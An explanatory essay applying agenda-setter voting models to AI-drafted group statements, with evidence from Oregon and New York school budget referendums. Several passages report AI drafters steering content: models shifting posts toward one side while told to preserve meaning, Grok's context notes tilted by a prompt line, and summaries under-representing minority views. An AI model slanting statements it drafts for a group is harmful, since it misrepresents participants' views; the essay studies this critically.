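# Ratification votes, amendment rights and the power of whoever drafts a group statement

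## Group statements, their drafters and the votes that approve them

A group statement is a text presented as the position of a group after its members have given their views. Examples include party platforms, the consensus texts of online consultations, and the final reports of citizens' assemblies, in which a sample of residents studies a public question and makes recommendations. Large groups rarely write such texts together. Instead, a drafter writes the text and the members vote on it. The drafter may be one person, a small committee or, increasingly, an AI system. The vote is often a ratification vote, in which members can only accept or reject the text as it stands.

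A ratification vote gives the drafter an advantage. Members compare the text with what happens if it fails, so a text can lean towards the drafter's own wishes and still pass. Political economists have studied this since the 1970s in models of an "agenda setter", someone who alone decides which proposal comes to a vote. Most of those models concern budgets and laws, but roughly the same reasoning applies to a statement of a group's beliefs.

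### From opinions to a vote

Suppose a city council asks seven residents whether the voting age should fall to 16. The council is the convener, the body that organises the process. It writes the question, which already narrows the result, because the residents can debate lowering the age to 16 but will probably not discuss compulsory voting or the powers of the mayor.

The residents then write down their opinions. They control this step more than any other, at least when they do the writing themselves. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written without consulting their users opened with the same phrase. Opinions that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, though the comparison includes only 33 of them. Users could correct what their agents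 had written, but only 8 of the 91 users with an agent hosted on the platform ever revised an opinion. Some of the other 83 may have been content with what their agents wrote, but the data can't distinguish them from users who weren't paying attention. A convener who counts silence as consent can't make that distinction either.

The drafter then decides which points go in, how strongly to word them, and whether to include or omit an objection. Someone must also decide how many of the possible drafts the residents see, which is a separate power from drafting. On the HABERMOLT platform, for instance, the agents both write candidate statements and rank them, while in some of the alternatives that Low and colleagues tested, a central system wrote the candidates and the agents only ranked them. If the residents see only one draft, all the choosing among drafts has happened before they vote.

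The convener usually sets the remaining terms, the threshold and the fallback. The threshold is the number of votes a text needs to pass, which might be four of seven or all seven. The fallback, known in the models as the reversion point, is what takes effect if the residents reject the text. The council might keep an earlier statement in force, publish nothing, or write its own summary. Sometimes nobody specifies the fallback, and the residents have to guess what would happen if they voted no.

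### AI systems as drafters

AI mediators now draft group statements in seconds. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known one, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. A language model reads the participants' written opinions and generates many candidate statements. Another model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows the group the winner, or the top few. Participants write criticisms, which the system uses to produce new drafts. The paper notes that an ordinary chatbot with suitable prompts could fill the same roles, so a convener doesn't need a specially trained model.

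An AI drafter's text can be slanted because the model itself leans one way, even if nobody asked it to, or because the convener's instructions push it that way. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found both effects in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They studied social media posts, so their findings apply to group statements only by analogy, but rewriting other people's opinions without changing them is close to what a mediator does.

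They tested whether nine models favoured one side by asking them to draft or improve posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the voice and meaning of the original. They then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The model they report on in most detail, one of Google's Gemma models, pushed the posts it improved towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the others mostly behaved similarly. The models' stated views were a poor predictor of their edits, with a correlation of only 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion when asked but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction. A convener who vets a drafting model by asking for its views could easily miss a bias in its edits.

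Tsirtsis and colleagues studied how instructions affect a feature on X, formerly Twitter, in which the AI model Grok adds context to users' posts. They collected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts on abortion. On pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it, while on pro-life posts most of the claims were supportive and only 4% were opposed. The researchers then removed the four guidelines in X's prompt one at a time. Without the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives, the tilt toward pro-life posts was no longer statistically significant. That one line, in a template meant for posts on any subject, accounted for most of the tilt. The researchers could trace it because X publishes the template, but participants in a consultation will seldom see the drafter's instructions.

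Low and colleagues tested how the drafting prompt affects real group statements from ten deliberations. They gave the same model the same opinions, but replaced a prompt asking for what the majority would endorse with one telling the model to be specific. Two AI judges scored how close each statement came to a usable policy, on a scale of 1 to 5. One judge's average rose from 1.8 to 3.9 and the other's from 1.4 to 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether the specific version represented participants better. It won 26% of the clear-cut comparisons under one judge and 87% under the other. The experiment had no human raters, so it cannot settle whether participants would have minded. But it shows that a convener can change a group's statement a good deal without changing the opinions, the model or the vote.

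Some of the steering happens earlier, when developers build the system. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine's design puts too much weight on agreement and leaves people with little to do except produce and evaluate opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the wider criticism that the goal a system optimises, its training data and its method of combining views each build in an idea of what deliberation is for. A convener who buys such a system takes on those choices, perhaps without noticing them.

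### What approval leaves out, and the median as a yardstick

Suppose six of the seven residents accept the council's text. This means that they prefer it to the fallback, the only alternative they compared it with. If the fallback is bad enough, residents will accept a wide range of texts, including ones with opposing aims, so their acceptance doesn't show that the text is roughly what the group would have written for itself. To judge how far a drafter has moved the result, one needs some idea of which text would have won if any text could have competed.

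In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median participant's ideal beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on a line so that each person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The median participant is the person in the middle when everyone is ordered by their favourite points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of tax rates. A libertarian's favourite rate is lower than a socialist's, but both like a rate less as it moves away from their own ideal.

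Vlek (2009) gives the short proof step by step in *Duncan Black*. If a rival option lies to the left of the median ideal, the median participant and everyone whose ideal lies to the right of the median prefer the median ideal, because the rival is further from their own ideal in the same direction. When the number of voters, *n*, is odd, this group has at least (*n* + 1)/2 people, a majority. The same argument applies to options on the right. When *n* is even, the two middle ideals can tie, and a chair has to decide. Black assumed that people vote sincerely, for whichever of the two options they prefer.

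Suppose seven participants have ideal statements at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the voting-age example, a text near 0 might reject any change, one at 5 might propose a trial in local elections, and one at 10 might demand the vote at 16 in every election at once. The drafter wants 10. A proposed text needs four of the seven votes to pass, and if it fails, the group is left with a fallback at 1. Each participant prefers whichever text is nearer to their ideal, and accepts the proposed text if it and the fallback are equally near.

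The median is 5. Black's theorem requires only single-peaked preferences, however steeply they fall off on each side. The example also needs the assumption that people prefer the text nearer their ideal. Without it, we couldn't tell whether the participant at 4 would accept a text at 7 over a fallback at 1, since the two lie on opposite sides of that person's ideal.

The table shows how five possible texts fare against the fallback, and how four of them fare against 5.

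| Text at | Accept it over the fallback at 1 | Prefer it to 5 | Prefer 5 to it | Indifferent between it and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | – | – | – |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

All seven participants accept a text at 3, but four of them prefer 5 and only two prefer 3. A text at 7 passes with one vote to spare, but it also loses to 5 by four votes to two. The text at 3 has a higher approval rate than the text at 5 because it is closer to the fallback, so nobody rejects it. Ranking the texts by approval rate would therefore wrongly put 3 first.

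Black's theorem does not account for the drafter. It takes the options as given and compares every pair. "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions," Black wrote, in a passage that the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces. In a ratification vote, somebody has already chosen the only option on the ballot, and if that option is 7, the participants never get to vote on 5.

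The drafter's advantage is the distance from 5 to the adopted text, measured towards 10, so a text at 7 gives the drafter an advantage of 2. The median, 5, is the baseline for measuring power because an open contest of texts would have ended up there. It is not necessarily the fairest or wisest text. A group might have good reasons to prefer a statement that gives more room to the people at 2 and 3, or one that follows the evidence.

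### Where the analogy with budgets is loose

Unlike a budget, which is a single number, a statement can address several questions at once. The residents' text might take a position on the age itself, on which elections it covers and on civics lessons in schools, and a resident could be at 8 on one of these and at 3 on another. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that Black's conclusion does not carry over when options differ in more than one dimension. There may then be no text that beats all the others. For example, one resident might rank three texts A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Whichever text the drafter offers, two of the three residents would have preferred some other one, so there is no winning text to use as a yardstick.

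Discussion may help here by leading a group to see an issue along one shared dimension, which would make preferences single-peaked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this suggestion and says that evidence from deliberative opinion polls fits it, though more work is needed. This is less likely to happen when an AI mediator takes written opinions from people who never talk to each other.

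Words can also be vague in a way that a budget on a scale from 0 to 10 cannot. The resident at 3 might read "meaningful steps towards youth participation" as a 3, while the resident at 7 might read it as a 7. Low and colleagues found something similar. Statements that stayed close to what everyone shared tended to use generic language, while those that named an actor or a deadline lost some people's support. A drafter can therefore win votes by making a statement less specific.

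Many group statements are not binding. Tessler and colleagues describe the output of systems like the Habermas Machine as proposals meant to prompt further discussion and action, and they define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A participant who expects no consequences may approve a text out of politeness or fatigue, and if rejecting the statement changes nothing, it is hard to say what the fallback is. The example fits best if the text will have consequences, for example because a council has promised to act on it or a newspaper will report it as what residents think.

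Participants may also care whether the text includes their views, not only how close its position is to theirs. The model leaves this out because its voters consider only distance. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked 4,500 people to write their own opinion on a public question and then rate an AI-written summary of other people's opinions. They rated separately how well the summary captured their own view and how suitable it was as a basis for policy. The paper also found that AI summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. A resident at 2 might accept a text at 5 that fairly states the case against lowering the voting age, and reject one at 4 that never mentions it. The model would predict a "no" to both.

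## Why an accept-or-reject vote favours the drafter

In the seven-person example, a text at 7 passes even though 5 would beat it, and the drafter can push further still. We can work out how far with the agenda-setter model from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They built it with American school budgets in mind. A school board writes a budget, and residents can only vote yes or no. Economists at the time usually assumed that majority voting produces the median voter's preferred budget, because two candidates competing for office would both promise it. Romer and Rosenthal objected that many budgets involve no such competition.

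### The drafter's problem

The model has one drafter and *n* voters. The drafter knows what every voter wants and proposes one budget. Everyone then votes, and the budget takes effect if at least half vote yes. Otherwise a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The law sets the fallback, and the drafter cannot change it.

The drafter wants the largest budget that will pass. Romer and Rosenthal took this assumption from the economist William Niskanen's theory of bureaucrats, but they did not think the motive had to be selfish. A school superintendent may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the town. Voters weigh better schools against higher taxes, and their preferences are single-peaked. A voter says yes if the proposal is at least as good as the fallback.

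Write *b*ᵢ(*E*) = 1 if voter *i* votes yes on a budget *E*, and 0 if voter *i* votes no. The drafter's problem is then to

maximise *E*, subject to *b*₁(*E*) + *b*₂(*E*) + … + *b*ₙ(*E*) ≥ *n*/2.

The voters' wishes constrain the drafter only because the statement needs enough votes to pass. Once it has enough, the drafter gains nothing by winning more votes or by making the yes voters any happier than they need to be to vote yes.

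### How far each participant will go

The same reasoning works for a statement on the scale from 0 to 10, if people prefer whichever text is nearer their ideal. Call the fallback *s* and a participant's ideal *x*, and suppose *x* is above *s*. The participant accepts any text between *s* and *x*, because it is at least as near as the fallback. A text *t* on the far side of *x* is *t* − *x* away, while the fallback is *x* − *s* away. The participant accepts as long as

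*t* − *x* ≤ *x* − *s*, which means *t* ≤ 2*x* − *s*.

So the acceptance limit, the furthest text in the drafter's direction that this person still accepts, is 2*x* − *s*, which is as far above the ideal *x* as the fallback *s* is below it. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, give the same expression for the largest school budget that will pass when voters' preferences are symmetric.

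With the fallback at 1, the seven participants have these limits:

| Ideal | Acceptance limit | Vote on 9 | Vote on 10 | Choice between 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | No | No | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | No | No | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | No | No | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | Yes | No | 5 |
| 6 | 11 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| 7 | 13 | Yes | Yes | Indifferent |
| 8 | 15 | Yes | Yes | 9 |

A limit above 10 means the person will accept anything on the scale. The participants at 6, 7 and 8 would therefore vote for the drafter's ideal, but the drafter needs a fourth vote. The easiest to win is that of the participant at 5, who accepts nothing beyond 9. The drafter therefore proposes 9, which passes by four votes to three and gives the drafter an advantage of 4. In a direct vote against 5, the same proposal would lose by five to one, with one person indifferent.

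The participant at 5 decides whether the text passes but gains nothing from it, because the text and the fallback are both 4 points away. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal explain in *If at First You Don't Succeed* (1982) that a drafter with full information generally makes a proposal that leaves the decisive voter indifferent and barely passes. The result hardly depends on how people vote when indifferent. If the participant at 5 would vote no in that case, the drafter could propose 8.9.

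### Why the median participant cannot hold out

There is only one vote, and if the text fails the group gets 1, so the participant at 5 gains nothing by rejecting 9 in the hope of something better. If the drafter had proposed 8, rejecting it would have replaced a text 3 points away from this participant with a fallback 4 points away. In a contest between several texts, someone who turned down 9 could vote for a rival at 7, and 7 could in turn face a rival at 6. Romer and Rosenthal compare the drafter to a monopolist protected by barriers to entry, because nobody else can put a text on the ballot.

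The five participants with ideals from 2 to 6 could do better by acting together, since they all prefer 5 to 9. If they could bind themselves beforehand to reject anything above 5, the drafter would have to offer 5. A promise that wasn't binding might easily fail, though. Once 9 was on the ballot, the participant at 6 would do better to break the promise, since 9 is 3 points away and the fallback is 5 points away. Romer and Rosenthal leave coalitions out of their model, and note that forming one can be a heavy burden for the people who would gain from it.

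*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes a game in which one representative could not get a vote on a plan that would have left every group better off than no agreement. A language model played three representatives, each told to earn as many points as possible for its own group. If the vote failed, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first controlled the ballot and offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and because the game required unanimity, the offer failed and the groups got the lower scores. Under majority rule, the same votes would have passed the offer. The second representative could not put its own plan to a vote under either rule.

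### The bridge, and texts that everyone would scale back

In the seven-person example, the pivotal participant is also the median because everyone judges texts by distance alone, so people with higher ideals also have higher limits. Romer and Rosenthal use a story about a bridge to show that the pivotal participant and the median can be different people.

A highway department wants to replace an old bridge, which it must demolish to build the new one. Residents will pay through a special levy. Of three voters, voter 1 has the lowest ideal spending, voter 2 the middle and voter 3 the highest. Each voter also has an acceptance limit, the most spending they would vote for. The department wants to spend as much as possible and needs two votes, so it proposes the second-highest of the three limits.

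The voters' support falls at different rates as spending moves away from their ideals. When the old bridge is very poor, voter 1 will accept more spending than either of the others, despite having the lowest ideal, and voter 2's limit is decisive. As the old bridge gets better, all three limits fall at different speeds, which changes their order. The decisive voter is first 2, then 1, then 3, then 2 again and finally 1.

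A small change to the running example has the same effect. Suppose the participant at 5 minds a text that goes too far three times as much as one that falls equally short. They would then reject anything beyond about 6.3. The fourth-highest limit is now 7, which belongs to the participant at 4, so the drafter proposes 7. The participants at 4, 6, 7 and 8 vote for it and it passes, although the median participant, at 5, votes no. A drafter who studied only the median participant's views would misjudge what could pass.

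The bridge example also shows that a majority can approve more than anyone wants. If the old bridge is bad enough, the approved spending is higher than even voter 3's ideal, so all three voters would prefer to spend less. The original result of 9 is also higher than anyone wants. No participant has an ideal above 8, so all seven would rather have 8 than 9. Four of them vote for 9 anyway because 8 is not on the ballot.

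### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Rosenthal (1990) conceded in *The Setter Model* that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Predicting a result requires knowing what the drafter and the voters want, what the rules are, whether voters look ahead, and what information each side has.

The drafter in the model knows every participant's ideal and can count on everyone voting. Misjudging an ideal even slightly can leave the drafter much worse off. If the participant at 5 is really at 4.5, their limit is 8, so a text at 9 fails and the drafter ends up with 1 instead of 8. A drafter who is unsure of the limits therefore has some reason to ask for less.

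Even a proposer with all the facts may use them badly. In Ali's main experiment, the model Qwen3-Next-80B was given everyone's payoffs and reminded that its offer needed all three votes. In 54 of 60 games, it still made an offer that would have lost one group points, and the offer failed. When it was also told how many groups would gain from each plan, it failed in 29 of 60 games. The voters, unlike the proposer, behaved as Romer and Rosenthal would predict. They approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the group that stood to lose voted against each of the other 83. Because the games used points and only four possible plans, they are weak evidence of how well an AI system would judge support for a written statement.

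The assumption of a single issue limits whose vote the drafter can seek. On a line, the drafter in the example always needs the participant at 5. With two questions, such as the voting age and civics lessons, a participant who judges texts by distance accepts any text inside a circle centred on their ideal, with the fallback on its edge. The drafter can then look for the four participants whose circles overlap furthest in the direction the drafter wants. That may mean giving someone the civics lessons they want in return for accepting a more radical position on the voting age.

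It is safe to assume sincere voting when there is only one vote, because with two options and nothing to follow, even a calculating participant can do no better than vote for the one they prefer. If the drafter may come back with another text, a participant might reject an acceptable one to get a better one, as Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) point out in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. Yet Rosenthal and Zame (2022), in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, find that a drafter who is unsure what voters want, and can try again if the first text fails, does at least as well as with one attempt, even when voters anticipate the second text. Participants can fare even worse when there are several issues as well as several votes. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, prove that when options vary in enough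 ways, a drafter who can make a series of proposals gets their favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback.

People may also refuse a text because they resent being pressured. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, report experiments in which a proposer with sole control of the agenda could bargain with the voters but not impose its favourite outcome.

In more recent experiments, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025, *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*) found rather tougher proposers. Three students divided a sum of money by majority vote, and each had a known payoff if no proposal passed. In the single-round games, which are the closest to a ratification vote, 86% of proposals at the California Institute of Technology bought one partner's vote and left the third person less than 5% of the money. The proposer kept 77% on average in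 those proposals. At the University of California, Irvine, 68% of proposals did the same, and in nearly all of them the proposer picked the cheaper partner and kept 70% on average. Voters in these games showed no sign of caring about fairness, although they did in longer, more complicated games.

Proposers at both universities still got less than theory predicts, so 9 is better read as the most the drafter could get with one question and one vote than as a forecast. People approving a statement of their own beliefs might also behave differently from people dividing money, and the experiments don't show in which direction.

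### What the drafter wants

Romer and Rosenthal also consider a drafter who has an ideal and doesn't want to go beyond it. If that ideal can pass, the drafter proposes it. In the example, a drafter whose ideal is 8 proposes 8 and wins four votes, and one whose ideal is 7 proposes 7 and wins five. For any drafter whose ideal *d* is above the fallback, the adopted text is the smaller of *d* and 9, so the vote restrains only drafters who want more than 9.

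A drafter who shares the median participant's ideal proposes 5. It passes by six votes to one, and the drafter's advantage is zero. The fallback no longer matters, because a majority prefers 5 to any other point on the line. Sole control of the ballot does the median participant no harm here, but only because the drafter also wants 5, and the participants have no way to make the drafter propose it.

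In principle, the margin of a vote can suggest what the drafter wanted, since a proposal of 5 wins six votes and a proposal of 9 wins only four. Romer and colleagues looked for this pattern in budget referendums for the 1975–76 school year in 544 New York State school districts. The average "yes" vote on the first try was 63%, but voters rejected the budget in 142 districts. Small districts tended to win by wide margins. In larger ones the average was close to 50%, as expected if school boards there asked for as much as they could get. When districts tried again after a defeat, the average was around 50% whatever their size.

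The researchers concluded that district size mattered mainly because larger districts probably contain a wider range of opinion, which also narrows the margin. They also could not measure the fallback in districts whose budgets passed. A narrow result is therefore a reason to look at the drafter's instructions, but it is weak evidence that the text was slanted.

An AI drafter's text can end up away from the middle of the scale even if the drafter isn't aiming for any point on it. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine gave majority and minority views their proportionate weight in its first statements, but tended to give minority views too much weight after participants had criticised those statements. Some conveners might welcome that, but a ratification vote would rarely correct it. In the example, every text between 1 and 9 passes, so a majority would approve a text that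 leaned towards 3 by accident as readily as one deliberately pushed to 8.

### The case for letting one drafter control the ballot

Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that a vote on one proposal always produces a decision, while an open contest may not, and they did not conclude that controlled agendas are always bad. Black's theorem guarantees that an open contest has a winner when every option, including the fallback, lies on the same line. This guarantee does not apply if the fallback is a different kind of option, such as keeping an old bridge when the proposals are amounts to spend on a new one, or publishing nothing when the proposals are positions on the voting age.

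Suppose three residents have ideals at 2, 5 and 8, and the fallback is silence. The residents at 2 and 8 prefer silence to any text more than 2 points from their ideals, while the resident at 5 accepts texts up to 4 points away. The residents at 2 and 8 therefore prefer silence to a text at 5, those at 2 and 5 prefer a text at 3.5 to silence, and those at 5 and 8 prefer 5 to 3.5. Each pair is a majority, so an open contest could cycle indefinitely. A drafter who wants 10 can end the cycle by putting 9 to an accept-or-reject vote, because the residents at 5 and 8 will accept it.

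That is a decision, but all three residents would have preferred 8. When the fallback is on the scale, as in the seven-person example, an open contest would settle on 5, so the group doesn't need a drafter's monopoly to reach a result.

Romer and Rosenthal also observed that controlled agendas seem to minimise the time and effort of deciding, though they added that dictators do the same. Seven residents can read one draft and vote in a few minutes. Comparing ten drafts takes longer, and someone has to write them. AI systems have made drafts easy to write, so using a single draft now mostly saves the participants' time.

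## What happens if the statement fails

So far, the fallback for the seven participants has been at 1. If it is at *s* instead, the pivotal participant, at 5, accepts any text up to 10 − *s*. Raising the fallback by one point towards 5 therefore lowers the highest position that can pass by one point.

| Fallback | Furthest text that passes | How far the vote moves the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
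| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 or above | None beyond the fallback | 0 |

The drafter needs four votes. If the fallback is at 5, only the participants at 6, 7 and 8 would vote for anything higher, and if it is at 6, only two participants would.

Romer and Rosenthal proved that a lower fallback never hurts the drafter, as long as the fallback is below the median and on the same line as the proposals. This holds for any single-peaked preferences. Suppose someone prefers a text at 7 to a fallback at 3. With single-peaked preferences, the middle of three options is never the worst, so this person must prefer 3 to 1, and therefore 7 to 1. Lowering the fallback from 3 to 1 therefore loses the drafter no votes.

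They concluded that letting officials levy some tax without asking the voters can leave most voters better off, though they admitted that this looks perverse. In the example, if the drafter may publish a text at 4 without a vote, 4 becomes the fallback, and the drafter can pass 6 but no longer 9. Everyone except the participant at 8 prefers 6 to 9.

For the same reason, they had doubts about a 1976 bill in the US Congress that aimed to remove outdated spending by reviewing federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. If most members were unwilling to let a programme end, an agency that controlled the proposal could use the threat of a zero budget to ask for more. A convener who promises to start from a blank page takes a similar risk.

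### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was a good place to test the theory, because its law gave school districts very different fallbacks for reasons that had little to do with current opinion. A school board could levy a certain amount each year without a vote. Romer and Rosenthal give the formula, slightly simplified, as

fallback in year *t* = base × 1.06ᵗ⁻¹⁹¹⁶,

where the base depended on what the district had spent in 1916. By 1971 the formula multiplied the base by about 25, but many districts had a very low base, and some had a fallback of zero. To spend more, a board had to win a referendum. If boards simply proposed what the median voter wanted, two otherwise similar districts would spend the same whatever their schools had cost in 1916. If boards used the fallback as a threat, the district with the lower one would spend more.

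In many districts the fallback was too small to run the schools at all. Ladha and colleagues note that, in rare cases, districts closed their schools for several months after failed votes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported nine closures between 1976 and 1987.

Ladha and colleagues studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. Voters passed the board's first proposal in 69 districts and rejected it in the other 42. All 42 eventually passed a budget, 25 at the second vote, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth.

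The researchers estimated that the threat of closure applied when voters believed the fallback was below about $211 per student. The average first proposal was $957. Boards just below the line proposed about 14% more than boards just above it, although the standard error is consistent with anything from about 4% to 25%. Above the line, the results fit the simple model less well, because a 10% higher fallback went with proposals nearly 2% higher, whereas in the example a higher fallback forces the drafter to ask for less. Ladha and colleagues point out that theory gives no clear prediction once boards are unsure who will turn out to vote. The Oregon figures are decent evidence that a disastrous fallback helps the proposer, but they don't show the point-for-point trade-off in the table.

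They also show that neither side had full information. The researchers estimate that if a board in an average district asked for $50 per student too much, its expected "yes" vote would fall from 53.5% to 44.6%. Of the 42 boards that lost, 16 proposed the same amount again, 3 asked for more, and only 10 cut their request by over 2%. Boards may have expected the prospect of closure to bring supporters to the polls. Ladha and colleagues cite a Michigan district where a budget lost, then passed unchanged after more women with school-age children turned out.

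Voters seem to have overlooked almost all the money that districts received from the state, which averaged $229 per student and was part of the fallback. If voters had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the $211 line. The mistake helped boards because voters compared the budget with a fallback worse than the real one.

### Oregon raises the fallback

In May 1987, 56% of Oregon's voters approved a measure that let districts levy up to the last amount their voters had accepted, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. A district whose vote failed could now still spend at least as much as the year before, not adjusted for inflation. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) used the change to test the agenda-setter model again, and found that this "safety net", which lasted until 1990, sharply limited boards' ability to win large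 budgets by threatening voters with something worse.

This is stronger evidence than the 1971 comparison, because the state changed the fallback itself. But other things could still have affected the votes. The Christian Science Monitor reported that resistance to higher school budgets had coincided with a sluggish economy.

The safety net also had drawbacks. Critics were calling it a "safety noose" by September 1987, when 37 of the state's 304 districts were relying on it. Voters in Hillsboro rejected a $2.5 million levy, which led the district to cut 50 teachers. The superintendent in Gresham thought the new rule had given communities a false sense of security. *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989) reports that 48 districts were on the safety net by May 1989. One of them, Josephine County, had $800,000 less revenue than two years before. It had laid off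 65 employees and had no art, music or physical education teachers.

If a fallback budget is fixed in dollars, it buys less each year. Even if it starts close to what voters want, it can move away from that over time, which gives the board back some of its leverage. A proposed 1989 amendment in Oregon would have given 100 districts a tax base that could grow by up to 6% a year without a vote. About 59% of voters rejected it, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*, though many may simply have objected to higher property taxes.

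Even when the law fixes the fallback, a proposer may be able to make it more painful. In *The Local Response to Tax Limitation Measures*, Figlio and O'Sullivan (2001) found evidence that some US cities under a state tax limit made deeper cuts to teachers or police officers than to administrators, to try to get voters to override the limit. Parents in Hillsboro similarly accused their school district of "blackmail" in 1987, when it started the school year without buses two weeks before the levy vote, although the district may simply have been short of money.

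More recent Oregon votes also fit the theory, but only loosely. In May 2026, the Oregon School Boards Association (OSBA, 2026) reported from partial counts that most districts asking to renew an existing tax were succeeding, while every request for a new bond or levy was failing. A district that loses a renewal vote loses money it already has, so its voters face a worse fallback. But there were only ten requests, and voters may also have favored renewals because they don't raise taxes.

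### Why New York looked different

The median voter seemed to do better in New York, at least in the small districts that passed budgets by wide margins, where Romer and colleagues thought proposals were closer to what that voter wanted. They estimated that a district with 10,000 students would spend about 10% more per student than a similar one with 1,000.

New York's fallback was much milder than Oregon's. If voters rejected a budget, the board could adopt a "contingency" budget, which paid the teachers and kept the schools open but might drop activities such as interschool sports. Boards still tried to avoid contingency budgets. Of the 142 boards that lost their first vote, only 22 adopted one straight away, and 60 eventually did. Yet the researchers found no important difference in spending between districts on contingency budgets and the rest.

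The seven-person example shows how that could happen. Suppose two districts both have a median of 5, but the fallback is 6 in the first and 4 in the second. The first board can't pass anything above 6, so it settles for the fallback. The second board passes 6. Both districts end up spending 6, although the first lost its referendum and the second won.

New York's results are therefore compatible with Oregon's. When the fallback is close to what the median voter wants, a board that wants to spend as much as possible can't spend much more than that, so it is hard to tell from spending figures which kind of board a district has. The small districts are also a poor guide to a panel of seven, whose drafter is often an outsider the participants didn't elect.

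### Choosing a fallback for a group statement

The school referendums don't cover the fallbacks that a convener is likely to consider, so comparing them means relying mostly on the model.

The simplest fallback is to publish no statement. This outcome has no position on the scale, so the drafter's power depends on how much participants would mind it. Suppose each participant thinks having no statement is as bad as a text 2 points from their ideal. The drafter can then pass a text at 7. If they think it is as bad as a text 4 points away, the drafter can pass one at 9. If they would accept only texts within 1 point of their ideal, no text can get four votes. A convener can make participants more reluctant to end up with no statement without changing the draft, for example by announcing that the council will act only if the panel agrees on one. Holding the vote in the last ten minutes of a long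 weekend might have the same effect.

The convener's own summary is the easiest fallback to abuse. A council that wants 10 could promise a summary at 0, which would let the drafter pass 10. Participants might not believe the promise, since a council that favours votes at 16 is unlikely to publish a summary opposing them. But the council could instead write a summary at 10 and stop caring how the vote goes. Either extreme suits the council better than a summary near the middle.

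An earlier draft may be no safer as a fallback if the same drafter wrote it. If the drafter deliberately made that version poor, participants can be led to accept almost anything that replaces it. A statement that the group approved last year is harder to manipulate and works rather like Oregon's safety net, but it can preserve an old distortion. If the group approved 9 last year because the fallback was 1, its fallback this year is 9.

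Another option is to publish everyone's opinions as they wrote them. This leaves the convener with less to write, and most participants would probably prefer it to silence. Romer and Rosenthal's result holds even when the fallback isn't a position on the scale. If everyone likes one fallback at least as much as another, the drafter can do no better under the better-liked one, because anyone who would accept a text over the better fallback would also accept it over the worse one. So if nobody minds having their opinion published, publication gives the drafter no more room than silence, and probably less. The result no longer applies if even one participant would find publication embarrassing and prefer silence. The convener could still influence what readers notice by ordering the opinions or adding a headline, and a council that wanted a recommendation would get seven separate opinions instead.

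The group could also ask someone else for a new draft. If participants expect the second drafter to offer 5 and expect it to pass, then 5 is in effect the fallback, and the first drafter can't go beyond it. But if the second drafter also wants 10, and a second rejection would leave the group at 1, participants can expect only another text at 9. Whoever picks the second drafter therefore has much of the power to set the fallback. A convener could pick an ally, so it would be safer to let the participants choose the second drafter before they see the first draft.

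Publishing all views looks like the hardest of these fallbacks for a convener to exploit. Whichever fallback the convener chooses, it should commit to that choice before drafting starts. It doesn't need to find the exact median. If the median is 5, a fallback at 4 lets the drafter move the result only one point past the median, compared with four points if the fallback is 1.

Keeping the fallback vague creates a different problem, because participants may have to guess it from the draft. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) models votes in which only the proposer knows what will happen if the proposal fails. Voters may learn something about the fallback from the proposal, and the proposer takes this into account when choosing what to offer. Participants who receive a very ambitious text might reasonably wonder whether the drafter knows that the alternative is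 very bad. Announcing the fallback would help, but Oregon's voters seem to have misjudged theirs even though the law specified it. Printing the fallback on the ballot next to the draft would make it harder to miss.

### When the drafter offers no text

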